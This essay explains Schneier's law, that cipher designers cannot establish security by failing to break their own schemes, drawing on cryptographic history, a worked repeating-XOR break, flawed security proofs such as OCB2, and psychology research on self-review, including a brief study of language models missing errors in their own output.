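# Why designers cannot judge the security of their own schemes

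## What does it mean to say that anyone can design a cipher they cannot break?

Schneier's law is a maxim of cryptography, the craft of keeping information secret from people who intercept it. It is usually stated as "anyone can design a cipher that they themselves cannot break." It is named after the American cryptographer Bruce Schneier, who gave it its best-known wording in 1998, though similar remarks go back at least to 1841. Cryptographers invoke it when someone presents a new design and cites the inventor's failure to find flaws as a reason to trust it.

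### Ciphers, keys and breaks

A cipher is a method of scrambling a message so that only a holder of the key can read it. The readable message is called the plaintext, and the scrambled one is the ciphertext. The key is a secret, nowadays a string of bits, that selects one of the many scramblings the method allows. A recipient uses the key to reverse the process. Trying to read the message without the key is called cryptanalysis. Kahn (1973), in *The Codebreakers*, dates that word to about 1920. Earlier writers used "decipher" for both activities, and the nineteenth-century authors below often mean cryptanalysis by it.

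Block ciphers produce much of today's encrypted data. A block cipher takes a fixed amount of plaintext at a time, typically 128 bits, and repeatedly applies a short sequence of substitutions and mixing steps. Each repetition is called a round and uses different material derived from the key. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used block cipher, runs ten rounds with a 128-bit key. The strength comes from the repetition, because a single round would hide very little.

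Cryptographers also design tools that don't hide messages. A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint of fixed length, and it works only if nobody can find two inputs with the same fingerprint. With a digital signature, the signer keeps one key private and publishes another, which anyone can use to check signatures but not to forge them. "Scheme" is the general word for any such design, including ciphers.

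Cryptographers measure the strength of a scheme by its security level, in bits. A level of n bits means that the best attack takes about 2^n operations, so each extra bit doubles the attacker's work. An attacker can always try every key in turn. For a 128-bit key that means up to 2^128 trials, roughly 3.4 × 10^38, which would take about eleven trillion years on a machine that tested a billion billion keys a second. The key length therefore sets an upper limit on the security level, but the actual level may be far lower because a cleverer attack may exist.

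Academic cryptographers call an attack a break if it takes less work than the scheme's designers claimed any attack would take. A method that recovered a 128-bit key in 2^120 operations would count as a break, although the machine just described would still need some 40 billion years to carry it out. Other breaks can be run on a laptop. Schneier (2015), in *Amateurs Produce Amateur Cryptography*, cites attacks by Philipp Jovanovic and Samuel Neves on the home-made method for authenticating messages in the Open Smart Grid Protocol, a communication standard for electricity networks. One of these attacks needs four queries to the system and about 2^25 (some 33 million) simple operations, which take a computer a fraction of a second.

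In all such reckonings cryptographers assume that the attacker knows the whole method and lacks only the key.

### From Poe to Schneier

Edgar Allan Poe observed in *A Few Words on Secret Writing* (July 1841) that few people can be persuaded that it is not "quite an easy thing to invent a method of secret writing" that will baffle investigation. He had some evidence for this, having claimed in a weekly paper about eighteen months earlier that he could solve any cipher of a certain simple kind that readers sent in. Perhaps a hundred arrived, several with offers of a bet. By his own account he solved all but one, and showed that one to be a jumble of random characters.

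Poe also gave a reason why inventors go wrong. He imagined two beginners who start by reversing the alphabet, then try a random alphabet, arbitrary symbols, and finally a pair of pasteboard discs that turn against each other. Each step looks more secure to them. But Poe's discs stay still while the writer enciphers the message, so each letter has one fixed substitute throughout, as it did with the reversed alphabet. The added complexity, he wrote, "has no bearing upon the solution".

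Poe went too far elsewhere in the essay, where he claimed that "human ingenuity cannot concoct a cipher which human ingenuity cannot resolve". The mathematician Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that one cipher, the one-time pad, gives an attacker no information about the content of the message if the key is random, at least as long as the message, and never reused. The maxim does not depend on Poe's stronger claim, because most people who think they have made an unbreakable cipher can be wrong even if such ciphers exist.

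Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed mechanical computers, wrote in his 1864 autobiography that a striking feature of the art of ciphers is that everyone "even moderately acquainted with it" is convinced "that he is able to construct a cipher which nobody else can decipher" (excerpted in MacTutor's *Charles Babbage and deciphering codes*). He added that "the cleverer the person, the more intimate is his conviction", and said that he had shared it. He and Davies Gilbert, a President of the Royal Society, once compared the ciphers that each thought impenetrable and found that they had devised the same one, which made both men more confident in it.

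Their cipher also used two discs, but it was better than Poe's. The writer turned the inner disc after every letter, by an amount that depended on the letter just written, so the substitution kept changing. Babbage trusted this cipher for many years. Then, while explaining the rule to a friend, Dr Fitton, he had "an indistinct glimpse" of how to defeat it. Fitton did not believe him and supplied a test message. Babbage could not read it at first, but he proved that whoever enciphered it had not followed the rule. Fitton's sister, who had helped to compose it, had mistaken the procedure. By the next evening Babbage had read both the faulty message and a correct replacement.

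In his history, first published in 1967, Kahn applied the observation to inventors in general. He wrote that few false ideas have gripped intelligent men more firmly than the idea that, "if they just tried, they could invent a cipher that no one could break". One of his examples is Leonhard Euler, among the greatest mathematicians of the eighteenth century. In 1744 Euler sent a friend a message in a simple substitution cipher with a few alternative symbols, and said he believed nobody could decipher it.

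Kahn also identified a common argument among inventors, who count the possible keys to show that a cipher is secure. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has 26! possible keys, about 4 × 10^26, or a little over 2^88. An attacker trying one key a second would need about six quintillion years on average to find the right one, yet solvers usually break such ciphers in minutes because they can rule out many keys at once. If they guess that one symbol stands for *e*, and the frequencies of the other letters support the guess, they can discard every key in which that symbol stands for a different letter.

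The modern wording dates from October 1998, when Schneier (1998) published a "Memo to the Amateur Cipher Designer" in his newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*. He was then receiving about two new ciphers a week from amateurs. He told them that anyone, "from the most clueless amateur to the best cryptographer", can create an algorithm they can't break themselves, and that it isn't even hard. The hard part, he said, is creating one that nobody else can break, even after years of study. The shorter and now more familiar version, that anyone can design a cipher they cannot break, is a restatement that opens his 2015 post.

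The novelist and digital-rights campaigner Cory Doctorow named the maxim "Schneier's Law" in his *Microsoft Research DRM talk* (Doctorow, 2004). He said that anybody can devise a means of protection "so clever that she or he can't think of how to break it". His subject was copy protection on films and music, but his wording extended the maxim from ciphers to security systems of every kind. He concluded that designers can discover their mistakes only by describing the system to as many clever people as possible and asking them to break it.

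### Believing and being able

Poe, Babbage and Kahn say that people believe they can make a cipher that nobody will break, while Schneier and Doctorow say that people can always make a cipher that they cannot break themselves. Schneier drew this distinction in *Schneier's Law* (2011), where he set several of the older quotations beside his own. He was less concerned about the belief than about people offering their failure to break their own cipher as evidence that nobody else could break it.

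Even a modest inventor, who may not believe their cipher is secure, can design one they cannot break, because the standard is their own skill. Someone who can solve only simple substitutions need only add one step that goes beyond simple substitution. Schneier passes on a story about an amateur who kept bringing a cipher to a cryptographer. Each time the cryptographer broke it, the amateur changed it and again had a cipher that he could not break himself. After several rounds, the cryptographer showed him three envelopes, each containing an attack on the latest version. He let the amateur take one on condition that he not return until he had found the other two attacks himself, and the amateur never came back.

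The maxim means that every person can invent some cipher that he himself cannot break. To be secure, a cipher must resist everyone who might attack it, which is a much stronger condition. A designer who fails to break his own cipher has tested it against only one of those possible attackers.

Schneier grants that amateurs occasionally design strong ciphers, and he remarks that "given enough rounds, pretty much anything is secure", so much of the difficulty lies in making a cipher both strong and fast. The maxim concerns what designers can establish by failing to break their own ciphers, so it matters that Schneier includes the best cryptographers in it. In his view, a cipher that its designer cannot break is worth other people's time to examine if the designer is one of the world's best cryptographers, but not if the designer is a stranger. He therefore advises newcomers to start by breaking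 existing ciphers. Even an expert's cipher still needs years of analysis by others.

Schneier later described the maxim as an example of the Dunning–Kruger effect, the finding that people with little skill in a task tend to overrate their performance. The effect fits the amateur with the envelopes, but it fits poorly with the second half of Schneier's sentence and with Babbage's remark that conviction grows with cleverness. Euler did not lack ability, and an expert designer may judge his own skill accurately and still be unable to list the attacks he has not thought of.

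### A worked example

Suppose that a designer wants to encrypt files and chooses a random key of 16 bytes, which is 128 bits. The cipher combines the first byte of the file with the first byte of the key, the second with the second, and so on; after the sixteenth byte it starts again at the beginning of the key. The combining operation is XOR, which compares two bits and gives 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ. With m for the message, k for the key and c for the ciphertext, and with positions counted from zero,

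c_i = m_i XOR k_(i mod 16).

XORing with the same key byte again restores the original, so a recipient who has the key decrypts by repeating the operation. The designer inspects some output and sees gibberish, and decrypting with a few wrong keys gives more gibberish. He correctly calculates that there are 2^128 keys and that nobody could try them all. He looks for another attack, finds none, and claims a security level of 128 bits.

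Now an attacker obtains an encrypted image in PNG format. Every PNG file starts with the same 16 bytes, which identify the format and introduce the image's dimensions, so the attacker knows m_0 to m_15 without having seen the picture. XOR can be turned round to isolate the key:

k_(i mod 16) = c_i XOR m_i.

The first byte of a PNG file is 10001001. If the first byte of the ciphertext is 11010101, the first byte of the key must be 01011100. Fifteen more such operations give the rest of the key, which decrypts the whole image and every other file the designer encrypted under that key. Any 16 consecutive known bytes anywhere in the message would work too, because they use each byte of the key exactly once. The attack takes 16 operations, or 2^4, rather than the claimed 2^128.

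Cryptanalysts call this a known-plaintext attack, and it is an old idea. Babbage recalled, in the chapter that MacTutor excerpts, that when older boys at his school made ciphers he usually found the key once he "got hold of a few words". (They sometimes thrashed him for it.)

Knowing part of the message makes the work easy, but an attacker can manage without it. Bytes that stand 16 places apart share a key byte, and XORing them cancels it:

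c_i XOR c_(i+16) = m_i XOR m_(i+16).

The right-hand side contains no key, only a relation between two pieces of the message. If the message is a long English text, the attacker can also group every sixteenth byte of ciphertext and try the 256 possible key bytes on each group separately, keeping the one that produces letters in the proportions of ordinary English. The sixteen groups require 16 × 256 = 4,096 trials. The designer multiplied the possibilities for the 16 key bytes together, as though an attacker had to guess them all at once, but the cipher lets an attacker find them one at a time, so the trials for each byte should be added instead.

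People have invented this cipher, or close relatives of it, many times. The Vigenère cipher, which dates from the sixteenth century, does with letters and a repeated keyword what the designer's cipher does with bits. Plan 28's *Babbage as code breaker* (2013) recounts that a Bristol dentist named John Thwaites announced it as his own invention in 1854. Babbage recognised it, Thwaites challenged him to crack it, and Babbage did, but he did not publish his method. Friedrich Kasiski found the method independently and published it nine years later. Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the email encryption program PGP, devised a related scheme at college in the early 1970s that added a stream of computed, random-looking numbers to the message. A reader's comment on Schneier's 2011 post quotes Zimmermann recalling that he thought no intelligence agency could crack it. Years later he found the same scheme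 in introductory textbooks, as a homework exercise in elementary cryptanalysis.

The designer in the example showed that the right key restores the file, that the output looks disordered, and that an exhaustive search would take too long. He never considered what an attacker could do with part of the plaintext, compared positions that share a key byte, or asked whether someone could solve for part of the key separately. If he had XORed each file with a fresh random key of the same length, he would have had a one-time pad, and his tests would have given the same results.

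## What does a designer's failure to find an attack show?

The designer of the repeating XOR cipher learned very little from his tests because a failed search for an attack cannot establish much. People do overrate their own work, but an unbiased designer would have learned no more from the same tests.

### Attacks and failed attacks

A failed attack shows only that one method, applied with one person's skill, did not break the scheme, whereas a successful attack proves the scheme is broken, since anyone can repeat it. A designer cannot try every method, because some have not been invented yet. He also has to close every route to the key or the plaintext, because an attacker needs only one.

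Suppose a scheme could go wrong in 50 separate places, and the designer has a 99% chance of handling each one correctly. The chance that he gets all 50 right is 0.99^50, or about 61%. A designer who is almost never wrong about a detail would still produce a flawed scheme about two times in five.

The user has the advantage in computing effort, because a longer key adds almost no work for the user. But the attacker starts from the finished design, picks whichever part looks weakest, and can use methods that other people published after the designer stopped work.

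Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, shows that in computer security in general, one attack can refute a designer's claim that his measures are sufficient, but no observation can confirm it. He counts a system as secure if bad outcomes will not happen to it. That is a statement about the future with no end date, so nobody can observe that it is true. Even ten years without a break-in do not show that a system is secure, because one may still come.

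Herley also argues, less obviously, that observation cannot refute a claim that a security measure is necessary. To refute it, a critic would have to show a system that is secure without the measure, and nobody can observe that a system is secure. Herley had used a six-character lower-case password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but this does not refute the advice that such passwords are insecure. The list of required measures can therefore grow when someone finds a new attack, but no experience can justify removing a measure from it.

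As a result, the requirements accumulate. Herley (2016), in *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, a lecture on the same argument, combined the familiar rules that passwords should be random and never reused. A person with 100 accounts and 40 random bits per password would have to memorise 4,524 random bits, including which password belongs to which account. That is as hard as learning 1,361 digits of pi. Similarly, a cipher designer who adds a step for every attack he imagines cannot learn from the absence of attacks whether a given step was needed, or whether all the steps together are enough.

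Herley's argument limits what observation can prove, but it still allows evidence to make security more or less likely. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) proposes, following the philosophers Karl Popper and Imre Lakatos, that security claims should develop through counterexamples, much as scientific theories do. How strongly a failed search for attacks supports a scheme then depends on how likely the search was to find a flaw if there was one.

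### The value of a clean result

Suppose that 600 of 1,000 new designs have a flaw, and that the designer of a flawed scheme has a 20% chance of finding the flaw. Then 120 designers find one and withdraw their schemes. The other 880 truthfully report that they looked for attacks and found none, but 480 of their schemes are flawed. A designer's failure to find an attack therefore lowers the chance of a flaw from 60% to 480/880, or about 55%.

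In general, if p is the chance of a flaw beforehand and d is the chance that the search would detect it,

P(flaw, given that the search found nothing) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)].

The chance of a flaw falls so little because d is small. A designer who usually misses flaws will find no attack in most cases, whether or not his scheme has a flaw. If d were 80% instead of 20%, the chance of a flaw would fall to 23%. This is consistent with Schneier giving extra weight to an expert's unbroken cipher.

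Suppose five teams examine the original 1,000 designs, each with a 40% chance of finding a flaw. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that all five miss a flaw is 0.6^5, or about 8%. About 47 flawed designs then remain along with the 400 sound ones, so a surviving design has about a 10% chance of being flawed. With only one team, 360 of the 760 surviving designs would be flawed, or 47%.

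If all five teams find and miss the same flaws, the last four teams add nothing and the figure stays at 47%. Real reviewers probably fall between these extremes. Suppose a quarter of the flawed designs have flaws that nobody yet knows how to find. Even an unlimited number of independent teams would then leave 150 flawed designs among 550, or 27%.

### Do people who work separately make separate mistakes?

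In N-version programming, several people each write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, they will seldom fail on the same input, so the majority answer will be far more reliable than any single version. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption statistically in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

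Knight and Leveson's 27 programmers, graduate students and advanced undergraduates at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that decides from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 randomly generated test cases to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million further cases and compared their answers with those of a heavily tested reference program.

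Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst gave correct results on 99% of the cases. Yet two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If they had failed independently at the observed rates, this would have happened on about 126 inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Careless or overconfident programmers cannot explain this result, because most of the programs were more reliable than their programmers had estimated.

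The common faults that Knight and Leveson first analysed all involved programs from both universities, which makes copying an unlikely explanation. Several came from misunderstandings of the mathematics. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds its numbers. When checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one programmer allowed for an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others and lead different people into the same error.

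Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, disputed the findings along with three of his former students. They objected that the experiment had measured a casual process used by classroom programmers, with a small problem and too little testing. In their own experiment with six programs in six languages, they had removed 82 faults before accepting the programs and found only one identical pair. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA group had counted identical faults without testing whether failures coincided more often than they would by chance. Two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They also pointed to a NASA study of 20 programs from four universities, which reached the same conclusion as theirs and included one of the critics, John Kelly, on its team.

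The reply is convincing on the narrow question of independence, but it does not show how far better working methods might reduce the overlap. Knight and Leveson had limited their conclusion to the one problem they studied, and they claimed only that engineers who assumed independence would overestimate the benefit of extra versions. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, added that experiments cannot justify the assumption for software that must almost never fail.

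Writing programs differs from looking for flaws in ciphers, so the tenfold excess does not carry over. A study by Timothy Shimeall and Leveson, which the reply summarises, is more relevant because it examined how well testing finds faults. They tested eight program versions extensively and found that testing was unlikely to reveal the faults that caused shared failures. Knight and Leveson found this plausible because people who construct tests may well make the same mistakes as people who write programs. If cryptanalysis is similar, five reviewers who learned the same attacks as the designer provide less assurance than five independent reviewers would.

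### What a security proof covers

A proof of security is much stronger evidence than a designer's failure to find an attack. Such a proof usually shows how to turn any successful attack on the scheme into a solution to another problem, such as breaking AES. If nobody can solve that problem, nobody can break the scheme, even by a method the designer never imagined, provided that the proof's reasoning is correct and its definition of an attack covers what attackers do.

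The first condition can fail while the proof remains valid, as happened with the signature scheme HAWK. The second failed for DFC, a candidate in the competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that produced AES. DFC's designers had proved, under a particular mathematical model, that one of its components protected it against some kinds of attack. According to NIST's *Status Report on the First Round*, other cryptographers then attacked weakened versions of DFC by methods outside the model. The designers conceded that provable security "is not a panacea outside its domain of applicability", but maintained that it added value.

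A definition can also be so weak that it excludes nothing. In *Breaking Provably Secure Systems* (2010), the computer scientist Richard Lipton recalls a colleague who had a formula meant to express the security of his operating system. Lipton showed him on a blackboard that every function satisfied it. The colleague was unembarrassed and said they would have to find another formula to prove.

Faulty reasoning caused the failure of OCB2, a method of using a block cipher to encrypt a long message and attach a tag that reveals tampering. Phillip Rogaway published it in 2004 with a proof that it was secure if the underlying block cipher was. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopted it in 2009. *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue and Minematsu, 2018) showed that an attacker who obtained the encryption of a single message, and knew almost all of its content, could forge another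 that the recipient would accept as genuine.

OCB2 hides each block of the message by XORing it with a secret mask before it enters the block cipher. For most blocks it applies the mask again afterwards, but it omits this second step for the last block. With E for the block cipher, D for the mask and x for the input, the two operations are

D XOR E(D XOR x) and E(D XOR x).

The proof required these operations to behave as if they were unrelated. An attacker can break that requirement by submitting a shortened message. A block from the middle then becomes the last one, and the same mask and input pass through both operations. XORing the two results cancels E(D XOR x) and leaves D, the secret mask.

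Inoue and Minematsu came to break OCB2 while rereading its proof for educational purposes. They noticed what looked like a tiny gap and tried to repair it because they believed the scheme was sound. Within about three weeks of their announcement, other researchers had extended the attack to read encrypted messages. *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue, Iwata and colleagues, 2019) combines the results and proposes repairs with security proofs. Rogaway's page on *OCB* now labels OCB2 "Buggy! Don't use this." The attacks do not work on OCB1 or OCB3, the versions before and after it.

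Cryptographers had studied OCB2 extensively and, as Inoue and Minematsu remark, widely believed it secure because of its proofs. Anyone who took the proof as settled shared the designer's blind spot, so cryptographers had checked the scheme less thoroughly than one would expect from the number who had studied it. In a November 2018 post, the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein noted that OCB3 seemed safe but still called the story "terrifying".

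Cryptographers had been arguing about the value of such proofs for years. In *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2004), Koblitz and Menezes argued that the theorem-and-proof style of pure mathematics has limited relevance to the security of public-key systems and often produces confusing and misleading papers. In their later survey, *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, they collected examples of incomplete protocol descriptions and inadequate definitions. Some of the definitions ignored side channels, through which information leaks in, for example, the time or electrical power a device uses to compute.

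Oded Goldreich, a theorist who had written dozens of papers in the tradition under attack, considered these claims "utterly wrong". In *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, he accused the pair of philosophical errors and of misunderstanding a quarter-century of theoretical research. He thought they were attacking rigorous analysis itself, which he regarded as central to modern cryptography. But another theorist, Lipton, said that Koblitz had made some serious points, and joked that he might lose his "theory membership card" for saying so.

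OCB2 supports Koblitz and Menezes's warning that a published proof can mislead, but it does not show that designers would do better without proofs. There is evidence from software that proofs remove real errors. *The HACMS program*, a paper on a research programme for building software with mathematical guarantees, describes how John Regehr tested C compilers with randomly generated programs and reported 325 bugs. One of the compilers was CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof that it translates programs correctly. Its bugs were in a part that the proof did not cover and in the proof's model of the hardware. In six years of processor time, Regehr's team found none of the middle-stage bugs in CompCert that they had found in every other compiler. A machine check of that kind could have exposed the gap in OCB2's proof, but people would still have had to judge whether the definition of security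 and the assumptions were right.

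## Why do people miss flaws in their own work?

A designer's failure to find flaws in his own scheme is weak evidence that it is secure if his search would probably have missed them. His chance of finding them depends on his skill, but psychologists have also found that people search badly for flaws in their own ideas. None of the best-known experiments studied cryptographers. The participants were mostly students and online volunteers, who spent minutes on a task rather than months.

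### Tests that cannot fail

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind. Each student tried to discover the rule by writing down more sets of three numbers, with a reason for each choice, and Wason said whether each set fitted. He asked the students to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

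One student tried 8 10 12, then 14 16 18, 20 22 24 and 1 3 5. All four sets fitted Wason's rule, and she announced that the rule was to start with any number and add two each time. But the sets also fitted her own rule, so they could not show which was right. A set such as 1 4 9, which breaks her rule but fits Wason's, would have shown that hers was wrong. She tried 1 4 9 only after three more wrong announcements.

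Six students got the rule right at their first announcement, 22 got it wrong, and one never announced a rule. The successful students tried an average of eight sets before announcing a rule, and the others fewer than four. On average, the six successful students also tried 1.79 sets that conflicted with their stated reasons for every set that agreed with them, compared with 0.24 for the 22 who were wrong.

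Hearing that they were wrong helped some students, and ten found the rule at their second announcement. Yet 16 of the 31 sets that students wrote immediately after a wrong announcement still fitted the rule Wason had just rejected. Three students announced the same rule again in different words, apparently believing it was new.

Psychologists have repeated the task many times and still disagree about why most people fail at the first attempt. Wason thought that few people spontaneously try to refute their own beliefs, though he conceded that number puzzles might have taught his students to expect a single right answer. Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued in 1987 that testing cases that fit one's guess is usually sensible and can refute the guess. If a student guesses "increasing numbers" and the true rule is "increasing even numbers", testing 1 2 3 gets a "no". The strategy fails in Wason's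 task because the true rule is much broader than the obvious guesses.

Cipher designers are usually in that unfavourable position. A secure cipher would pass the tests that the designer of the repeating XOR cipher ran, but so would a vast number of insecure ones. Wason remarked that in real life "there is no authority to pronounce judgement on inferences", and a designer who works alone has nobody to tell him his conclusion is wrong.

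### Programmers and testers

Software testers also favour cases that a program should handle. If a program asks for the number of a month, a tester may try 3 and 11 but forget 0, 13 and the word "March". Laura Leventhal, Barbee Teasley and Diane Rohlman reported this tendency in *Analyses of Factors Related to Positive Test Bias in Software Testing* (1994). Expertise and a more complete specification reduced the tendency but did not remove it. Iflaah Salman, Burak Turhan and Sira Vegas later asked 42 graduate students to design tests from a written specification. The students wrote significantly more tests that followed the specification than tests that went outside it, and time pressure did not make the imbalance worse.

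These testers had not written the software, so pride of authorship cannot explain the result, and so having a second person review a scheme is not enough. A reviewer who just confirms that the scheme works as described may repeat the designer's tests, and only someone trying to make it fail is likely to run different ones.

Long before those studies, Glenford Myers advised programmers in *The Art of Software Testing* (1979) not to test their own programs. He thought that people who have just built something find it hard to switch to trying to break it. He also pointed out that a programmer who has misunderstood the task will probably carry the misunderstanding into the tests. For example, a programmer who believes that 1900 was a leap year will write a test that expects 29 February 1900 to be a valid date, and the faulty program will pass it. Another tester might catch the mistake, although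 Knight and Leveson's experiment suggests that they could share the false belief.

Myers relied on argument and professional experience rather than a controlled comparison. Programmers no longer follow the rule strictly, and many write routine tests for their own code and then have a colleague review it. His point about misunderstandings still holds, because a test can reveal an error only if the person who wrote the test knows the right answer.

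### The same work under another name

Daneman and Stainton (1993), in *The generation effect in reading and proofreading*, found that people had more trouble detecting errors in texts they had written than in texts by someone else. Earlier experiments had found that familiarity with another author's text could make proofreading easier, but Daneman and Stainton linked the difficulty to the extreme familiarity that comes from having produced the words. Their result is a weak guide to cryptography, because a writer who notices a misspelt word will recognise it as a mistake, while a designer can examine a weak step closely and still think it sound.

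An experiment on arguments more closely resembles the review of a design. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016), Trouche, Johansson and colleagues gave 237 online participants in the United States five short logic problems. The participants chose an answer to each and wrote an argument for it. They then saw the problems again, each with an answer and argument supposedly from someone else, and could change their minds. For one problem, the researchers presented the participant's own answer and argument as another person's, and said the participant had originally given a different answer.

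Afterwards, 53% of the participants said they had noticed, and the researchers left them out of the main analysis. The others rejected their own arguments 56% of the time, and did so more often when the argument was for a wrong answer (66%) than for a right one (41%). A second experiment, with 174 participants, gave similar figures: 58% overall, 69% for wrong answers and 43% for right ones.

The second experiment also measured how critical people were while they wrote their arguments. Participants first answered each problem intuitively, then had to justify their answer and could change it. On the problem that the researchers later manipulated, 141 people kept their first answer and 23 changed it. Participants were about as likely to abandon a right answer as a wrong one, so writing an argument did little to expose mistakes.

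The exclusions leave room for doubt. In the first experiment, 64% of those who had solved the manipulated problem noticed the trick, compared with 41% of those who had not. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, a magazine article named after the paper, therefore suggested that some of the remaining participants may have paid little attention to the problems or to their own answers.

The trick also gave the argument a new author and the participant a new opinion at the same time. Anyone who stuck to that opinion counted as having rejected the argument, even if they had barely read it. And the trick attributed the correct answer to participants who had been wrong, without telling them it was correct. Seeing that answer may have helped them find the flaw in the argument for the other one, and no reviewer of a cipher gets that kind of help.

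Trouche and colleagues consider disagreement as important as authorship. They argue that people examine an argument carefully when they reject its conclusion and superficially when they accept it, whoever wrote it. If so, a reviewer who expects a scheme to be secure may be nearly as lenient as its designer. Cryptographers' long trust in OCB2 fits this explanation.

### The same error in a language model's own output

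Researchers can make a cleaner comparison using language models, the AI systems that produce text, because they can present the same error and change only its apparent source. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested 14 openly available models by placing each error either in a user's message or in the model's own output. Of the errors the models could correct in a user's message, they failed to correct an average of 64.5% when the same errors appeared in their own output.

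Inserting the word "Wait" after the error reduced this gap by 89.3%, so the models were evidently able to make many of the corrections but did not. Tsui linked the gap to training. Models that had seen few examples of writers correcting themselves rarely produced words such as "wait" after their own errors, although they did when assessing someone else's.

Because the errors were planted, the experiment did not measure how well models catch mistakes they make unprompted. Its figures also describe models from 2025 and may not hold for later ones. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) repeats the figures and looks for a mathematical explanation of why producing text should suppress the detection of errors in it. Neither work implies that people and language models miss their own errors for the same reason.

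### Judging one's own judgement

A designer cannot easily make up for this by being honest about how well he understands his scheme, and Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed why in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* reports that participants in their study rated on a seven-point scale how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zips and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again.

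Rozenblit and Keil found that people rated their understanding of how things work lower after trying to explain them. People overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Revealing the Illusion of Explanatory Depth Can Hinder Persuasion* reproduced the fall in ratings for political policies, with a much larger sample than earlier studies. The claim that explaining a policy also makes people's opinions of it more moderate has not replicated consistently.

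Experts have the illusion too. Matthew Fisher and Keil found in *The Curse of Expertise* that graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their degree subject, apparently because they did not realise how much they had forgotten. A designer is less likely to have forgotten the details of a scheme he has just finished, but he may never have worked out why each step is necessary. Writing down the reasons, or explaining them to someone, is an easy way to find out, as Babbage discovered when he explained his cipher to Dr Fitton.

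Knowing about such biases does not seem to protect people from them. Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross reported in 2002 that people considered themselves less prone to various biases than the average American, their classmates in a seminar, or fellow travellers at an airport. In a follow-up study, participants who had rated themselves better than average still insisted that their ratings were accurate after reading how a bias towards such ratings could have affected them.

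FORRT's *The Bias Blind Spot*, an entry in a database of replication studies, lists the outcome of a 2021 replication as mixed. Across the replication's three experiments, 969 participants again rated themselves as less biased than others, by about one standard deviation. Unlike the original participants, they also rated themselves as having fewer ordinary shortcomings than others, by about a third of a standard deviation. The gap was still larger for biases, so the main finding held. Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich found in 2012 that people with greater cognitive ability did not have a smaller blind spot, which agrees with Babbage's remark about clever people and their ciphers.

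The evidence for the Dunning–Kruger effect, which Schneier used to explain his maxim, is more contested. People who score lowest on a test have often been unlucky as well as unskilled, so even a reasonable estimate of their own ability tends to look too high compared with their score. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* notes that this statistical effect, regression to the mean, explains part of the finding, and that researchers still debate how much.

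### What an author knows

Cryptographers should have some advantages over the people in these experiments. They are trained to attack schemes, may spend years on one design, and expect rivals to examine it. This probably makes them less inclined than Wason's students to run only tests that their scheme will pass. But a designer may have staked his reputation on a cipher, while Wason's students had no stake in their guesses. The experiments give good reason to expect that a designer will find fewer flaws in his scheme than an equally skilled outsider would, but they don't show how many fewer. Measuring that would require giving cryptographers flawed schemes of their own and of other people's and comparing what they found.

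Authors do have the advantage of knowing their design better than anyone else. They know what it is supposed to do, so they are well placed to spot a departure from it, as Babbage did in Fitton's test message. They also know which step they shortened to gain speed, which constant they chose without much thought, and which attack almost worked on an earlier version. Myers made an exception to his rule for similar reasons. He thought the original programmer was the best person to correct an error once somebody had found it.

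This knowledge helps much less with questions the author never thought to ask. The designer of the repeating XOR cipher knew every fact about its construction that the attacker later used, but he still missed the attack.

Designers can share most of their knowledge of a scheme by publishing the reasons for each step, the versions they rejected and the parts they trust least. A reviewer who reads this gains much of their advantage. It is far harder for designers to see the scheme as a reviewer does, because they cannot stop believing their own assumptions just by deciding to.

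## Does experience in breaking ciphers make someone fit to design them?

Cryptographers try to get around this problem by expecting people to spend years attacking other people's schemes before they design their own. While writing his 1994 textbook, *Applied Cryptography*, Schneier heard a maxim that the only good designers were people who had spent years analysing existing designs. He based his advice to amateurs on it, telling them to practise on ciphers that others have already broken, without looking at the answers, and then to break one that nobody has broken and publish the attack. He warned that nobody will take their designs seriously until they have done this.

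### How cryptographers choose what to examine

The rule saves reviewers' time. In 1998, Schneier was receiving two amateur ciphers a week. Analysing each for 40 hours would take more than 4,000 hours a year, enough work for two full-time analysts. Schneier's team took over 1,000 hours to analyse Twofish, the cipher it entered in the AES competition. At that rate, the amateurs' ciphers would occupy about fifty people. Most conferences therefore rejected designs by unknown authors unless extensive analysis came with them, but accepted attacks by unknown authors.

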